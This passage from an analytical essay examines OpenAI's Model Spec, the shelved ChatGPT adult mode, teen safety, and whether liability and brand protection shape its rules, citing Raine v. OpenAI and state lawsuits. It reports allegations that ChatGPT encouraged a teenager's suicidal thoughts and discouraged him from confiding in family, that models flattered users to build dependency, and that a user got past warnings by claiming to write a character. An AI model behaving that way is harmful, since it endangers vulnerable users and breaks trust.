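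OpenAI's answer was that adult mode would be opt-in and users would have to verify their age before turning it on, so a teenager whom the prediction system missed would still face another check. The value of that check depends on how well verification works. *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026), a summary of press coverage, attributes the unacceptable error rates to verification, whereas eWeek attributes the problems to prediction. If eWeek is right, the second check might have solved much of the problem.

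No age check is perfect, and cinemas sometimes let in a fifteen-year-old. But Altman's comparison with films is limited because a chatbot adapts to the user and can continue the relationship for months, while a film is the same for everyone and ends after about two hours.

Children whom OpenAI correctly identifies also need a version of ChatGPT that protects them. In October 2026 the child-safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the product failed in five key areas, and Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that its promised guardrails were not working properly. These findings weaken the case for the bargain Altman offered, in which adults would gain freedom because teenagers had separate protection,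 though they do not show that erotica would harm adults.

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, makes the opposite complaint, that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful but withholds the safer version from adults. He sees the teen version as an admission of this. A defender of user freedom would reply that some adults want a warm or flirtatious chatbot, and that imposing a fourteen-year-old's limits on them is paternalistic. Adults could also choose stricter limits for themselves. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes the model more cautious about graphic violence and about sexual or romantic roleplay. But Elgan has a point about defaults, because people who are becoming dependent on a chatbot may be the least likely to look for that setting.

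### Whether the mental health risks had fallen

Altman's promise rested on his claim that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems. On 3 October 2025 the company updated GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to recognise distress better and direct people to crisis services. On 27 October it reported that a recent update had cut the share of replies in mental health conversations that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. It also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users around that time, so the first figure comes to about 1.2 million people.

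These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since any group of that size includes many people in crisis. The reduction is in how the model replied, judged by OpenAI's own standards. It is little evidence of what happened to users afterwards, so it doesn't show that any such harm had stopped.

Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI before leaving in 2024, made a similar objection in the *New York Times* on 28 October. He wanted the company to prove that it had dealt with the problems before it brought erotica back. OpenAI had published the new estimates without earlier ones for comparison, so readers could not tell whether matters were improving. Adler asked it to report such figures regularly, perhaps every quarter. This was a modest request, since OpenAI could keep its plan and would only have to show the evidence for a claim it had already made.

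OpenAI was also still writing the relevant rules. The Spec of 27 October, nearly two weeks after Altman's post, extended the guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania and added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages the model from fostering isolation or emotional reliance. That section has root-level authority, so even a verified adult cannot override it. An adult who treats ChatGPT as a romantic partner would therefore test both the freedom Altman promised adults and the limit on emotional reliance.

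There may be many such users. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a survey of 1,012 American adults by the counselling practice Vantage Point, in which nearly one in three reported at least one intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. That share seems high, and a single survey is weak evidence for it. OpenAI's advisers worried about the same kind of attachment and, according to the summary of press coverage, warned that the feature could become a "suicide coach". Cuban had said it might harm young adults psychologically, and an age check is designed to let them through.

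### Delay and shelving

OpenAI did not release the new mode in December 2025. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said that month that she expected it in the first quarter of 2026. Near the end of that quarter, OpenAI postponed it again. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*, the company still wanted to release an adult mode but said it would "take more time". It gave no new date.

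On 25 March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The report described objections from staff, investors and advisors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, relying on the newspaper's anonymous sources, describes investors' criticism and internal resistance as decisive.

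OpenAI's own explanations were milder. It confirmed the hold to the press and said it was concentrating on other products, as TechSpot reports. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. In October, Altman had said that OpenAI could relax the restrictions safely, which is hard to reconcile with the company wanting research on one of the main risks five months later. OpenAI may have good reason to wait for the research, but it had the same reason not to promise a date.

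OpenAI has not formally cancelled the plan. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotica. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's model release notes up to 24 November, does not mention a launch either. Those notes do not cover every ChatGPT feature, but there is no sign that OpenAI had kept its promise by December 2026.

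The October 2026 Spec did not revive it. OpenAI's release note mentions adjustments to some defaults but no change to the rule on erotica. But OpenAI made its general argument against paternalism more explicit. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". This warning is about the model's judgement, and OpenAI still decides what adults may read.

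## The case that liability and brand shape the rules

OpenAI openly lists its own protection among the purposes of the Model Spec. One of the three broad objectives in the May 2024 draft was "Reflect well on OpenAI", which the company explained as respecting social norms and the law. By October 2025 OpenAI had a blunter goal, to keep its licence to operate "by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". It listed this beside empowering users and preventing serious harm, and acknowledged that the three goals can conflict. Critics who stress the company's self-interest think this goal explains many of the rules.

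The October 2026 version is less clear about the goal of protecting the company. OpenAI organised that text around five values that do not include it. But those values describe how the model should behave, so OpenAI could have kept the goal for itself without listing it there.

OpenAI answered the suspicion in March 2026, writing that the Spec's opening goals are "not meant to be a direct instruction to the model", which should follow the chain of command instead. A model that refused a lawful request because the answer might embarrass OpenAI would therefore be making a mistake. But OpenAI also said in the same post that the opening goals should help settle cases where it is unclear how to apply the Spec. Most disputed refusals are unclear cases, so the goal of protecting the company could matter most in them.

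The company's interests can also enter the rules through the people who write them. Staff from the legal, communications and global affairs teams comment on the Spec along with researchers and engineers, and representatives of many departments approve the final changes. Any large company would have its lawyers read such a document, so their involvement is only weak evidence that they decide what goes into it.

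Many who accuse OpenAI of putting itself first are its opponents in court. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for a family whose son died by suicide, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous product to market to win the AI race. Matthew Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, accuses AI companies of deliberately putting emotional intimacy before safety. These critics mostly think ChatGPT refuses too little because OpenAI wanted growth, while others complain that fear of lawsuits makes it refuse too much. Self-interest could explain either fault, so the accusation is hard to disprove unless it is tied to specifics, such as which requests get the strictest rules, what prompts OpenAI to change those rules, and whether it keeps them when they cost money.

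### Song lyrics and tobacco

The root-level rule on creators' rights, which nobody can override, forbids the model to reproduce the lyrics of a copyrighted song. Yet the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising ethical objections. Smoking kills millions of people a year, while copied lyrics cost their owner a little income, and the user can usually find them elsewhere.

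Legal exposure explains this pair better than severity of harm does. Nobody is likely to sue OpenAI for helping to plan a lawful business, but authors and publishers have been suing it since 2023. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss authors' claims that ChatGPT's answers infringed their copyrights. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025), he relied on two answers about novels by George R.R. Martin. The ruling only let the claims proceed, but it showed that OpenAI could face lawsuits over ChatGPT's answers as well as its training data.

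There is also a moral case for the difference. When the model prints lyrics, it does the copying itself, whereas any harm from a business plan it writes depends on what the founder, the regulators and the smokers do next. Musicians also have a real interest in being paid. These reasons would justify a rule against copying, but they are weaker grounds for giving that rule the same authority as the ban on helping to build weapons.

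One pair of examples could mislead, so it helps to compare a few more. The middle columns below are rough judgements, not OpenAI's own.

| Request | Possible harm | Risk to OpenAI | Treatment in the Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for a biological weapon | Mass death | Very high | Never allowed |
| Full lyrics of a song | Lost income for the owner | Copyright suits | Root-level ban |
| Erotica for an adult | Little to anyone else | Bad publicity | System-level ban with exceptions |
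| Medical advice | Injury or death | Lawsuits | Inform without giving regulated advice; developers can change this default |
| Tobacco business plan | Serious but indirect | Low | Write it without moralising |

The risk to OpenAI explains the strict treatment of lyrics and erotica better than harm does. Both explain refusing the weapon recipe, but neither explains allowing medical advice. A wrong answer can kill someone and lead to a lawsuit, so one might expect a cautious company to ban such advice outright.

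In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Despite the legal risk, OpenAI wants the model to discuss medicine, probably because so many people find that useful.

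### The February 2025 revision and the new administration

Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January 2025. Just over three weeks later, OpenAI released the version of the Spec that made intellectual freedom its main theme. Republicans had long accused technology companies of suppressing conservative opinions, so it was natural to suspect that OpenAI wanted to please the new government.

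OpenAI instead attributed the revision to feedback and research since the first draft, according to The Verge, which also noted that the release came during an intense debate about AI safeguards. Three weeks is a short time to rewrite a document of that length, but Trump had won the election in early November, which gave OpenAI about three months to adjust.

The revision's rule that no topic is off limits would please people who thought ChatGPT was censoring them. But two other changes don't look like concessions to the new administration. OpenAI turned its default against hateful content into a rule that no user or developer could override, and it stopped treating "everyone's entitled to their own beliefs" as a good way to end an argument. Users and developers had also been asking for looser rules on adult material since the first draft, well before the election.

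Safety evidence doesn't explain the revision very well either. OpenAI released test prompts with it, but these measure whether a model follows the rules, not whether the new rules cause less harm than the old ones. Most likely, OpenAI was already moving in this direction and the political climate made the change easier to announce.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* has seven claims, including strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The Raines say ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, told him about methods, and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also say OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because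 the company put engagement first.

In an amended complaint that October, the Raines accused OpenAI of loosening the Spec's rules on self-harm before Adam died. They say the company removed a safeguard that automatically ended conversations when a monitoring system detected suicidal thoughts or plans. They also argue that the instruction to "assume best intentions", which OpenAI presents as a form of respect for users, was a design defect because it overrode a safeguard that would have directed him to crisis services.

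The dates only partly support the family's argument. OpenAI revised the Spec two months before Adam's death, but by the family's account ChatGPT began giving him dangerous information in January, before the revision. The revision can't explain how the problem started, though it might have made it worse. The earlier changes, around the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, fit the argument better.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown risk factors for years before he used it, and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said that he had found information about suicide elsewhere and had got past ChatGPT's warnings by saying he was building a character. It argued that he had broken its terms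 of service, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

The last argument resembles OpenAI's 2024 comment on the shoplifting example, in which it blamed the user for any misuse of the answer. If users are responsible for what they do with an answer, OpenAI can give them more freedom and accept less of the blame. Holding the user responsible is more reasonable when the user is an adult shopkeeper than when the user is a suicidal child.

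The crisis prompts help OpenAI's case, but a hundred referrals would not make up for one answer that helped him plan his death. Readers also can't easily judge the full conversations because OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, although it later wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI tightened its safeguards soon after the suit. That month it announced parental controls and said GPT-5 would offer crisis resources more readily. Altman published his essay on teenage safety three weeks later, the same week the Raines testified before Congress. The October 2025 Spec extended the guidance on mental health.

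This sequence suggests that outside pressure mattered, but a death is also evidence of harm, and a responsible company would respond to it even without a lawsuit. It therefore matters what OpenAI knew before the suit. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, writes in its *Litigation Case Study* that self-harm flags on Adam's account increased tenfold. If staff saw those flags and did nothing until the family sued, the pressure prompted the changes. But if nobody read the flags, which came from an automated system serving hundreds of millions of people, OpenAI may have learned of the danger from the suit.

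A California court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine among the suits covered by a petition for coordination. By 1 December 2026, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In the case the article describes, the father of a 15-year-old who died in April 2026 says that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when his son spoke of killing himself.

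A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families may not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. They could argue, as the Raines do, that it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) discusses this theory. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. If so, the families would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence. A ruling for the families would give OpenAI a stronger financial reason to tighten its rules.

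### Lawsuits by state governments

Governments have added to the pressure. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October with separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims while selling a harmful product. The states' examples include dangerous medical advice and a failure to discourage suicide. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Texas sued that month too, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

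The Spec of 29 October 2026 was not much stricter about refusals, which counts against the idea that legal pressure drove every revision. But OpenAI had probably written most of it before the states sued, and its lawyers may have worried that sudden changes would look like an admission, so the next revision will be a better test.

### When the rules cost money

In a section of the Spec called "No other objectives", OpenAI commits to making answers benefit users, and to not optimising them for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The wording lets OpenAI decide which long conversations are beneficial, when one may help a student and another may harm a lonely person. The company also says that some of its commitments concern its intentions in training and go beyond what anyone can measure directly in the model's behaviour, so outsiders can't verify this one just by testing ChatGPT.

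After Altman promised erotica for verified adults, critics accused OpenAI of trying to win subscribers. He had earlier acknowledged the commercial appeal of such features in a remark about a "sex bot avatar." Allowing erotica doesn't break the commitment if adults want it and it doesn't harm them, but it would be a problem if OpenAI designed the feature to keep them talking.

OpenAI then shelved the plan and presumably gave up some income. Investors were reportedly among those who objected, so the decision doesn't necessarily show that OpenAI put principle above profit. They may have thought the damage to OpenAI's reputation would cost more than the new subscriptions would bring in. The decision is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that OpenAI was simply seeking subscribers than against the idea that it was protecting its brand.

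Engagement is a harder test because it affects ordinary conversations. The states cite flattery and imitation of human emotion in some of OpenAI's models as evidence that the company manipulates users to build dependency. The Spec discourages flattery and emotional reliance, so a model that behaved this way would break OpenAI's rules. That could happen unintentionally, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, and a model trained on their preferences can learn to flatter. But if OpenAI knew of the problem and left it alone because usage was rising, the written commitment would mean little.

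Looser rules can also be good for business. OpenAI justifies the latitude it gives developers by saying in the Spec that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users "will be less competitive in an open market". The same must be true of OpenAI. Telling the model to stop lecturing people about tobacco respects their freedom and also gives them less reason to switch to a competitor.

### Why the motives are hard to separate

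Liability usually arises from harm. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, which depends partly on how likely and serious the harm was and how easily the company could have prevented it. A company that wants to avoid such claims must therefore consider many of the same things as one that wants to protect people. When ChatGPT withholds bomb-making instructions, for example, it may save lives and also keep OpenAI out of court, so the refusal would look the same under either motive.

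Answering too freely is also a legal risk. OpenAI faces lawsuits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow who says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has told the court that the First Amendment can't shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

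OpenAI's defence in the first suit starts from the same premise as its case for safe completions, that a model often can't tell what a user intends. This uncertainty helps the company deny that it should have foreseen a crime.

If avoiding lawsuits were OpenAI's main aim, however, ChatGPT would probably refuse far more than it does, because a person harmed by an answer may have a legal claim and a person refused needlessly rarely does. Yet OpenAI has told its models to refuse less on many subjects. It has also published its rules. A company that cared only about liability would have published less, since opponents can quote the rules against it, as the Raines did with "assume best intentions".

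Concern for the brand is harder to rule out, because both a harmful answer and a ridiculous refusal can embarrass OpenAI. The San Francisco cases may provide better evidence. If the families obtain internal messages about the self-harm rules, these could show what OpenAI's staff knew about the risks when they changed the rules, and whether anyone argued for the changes on commercial grounds.
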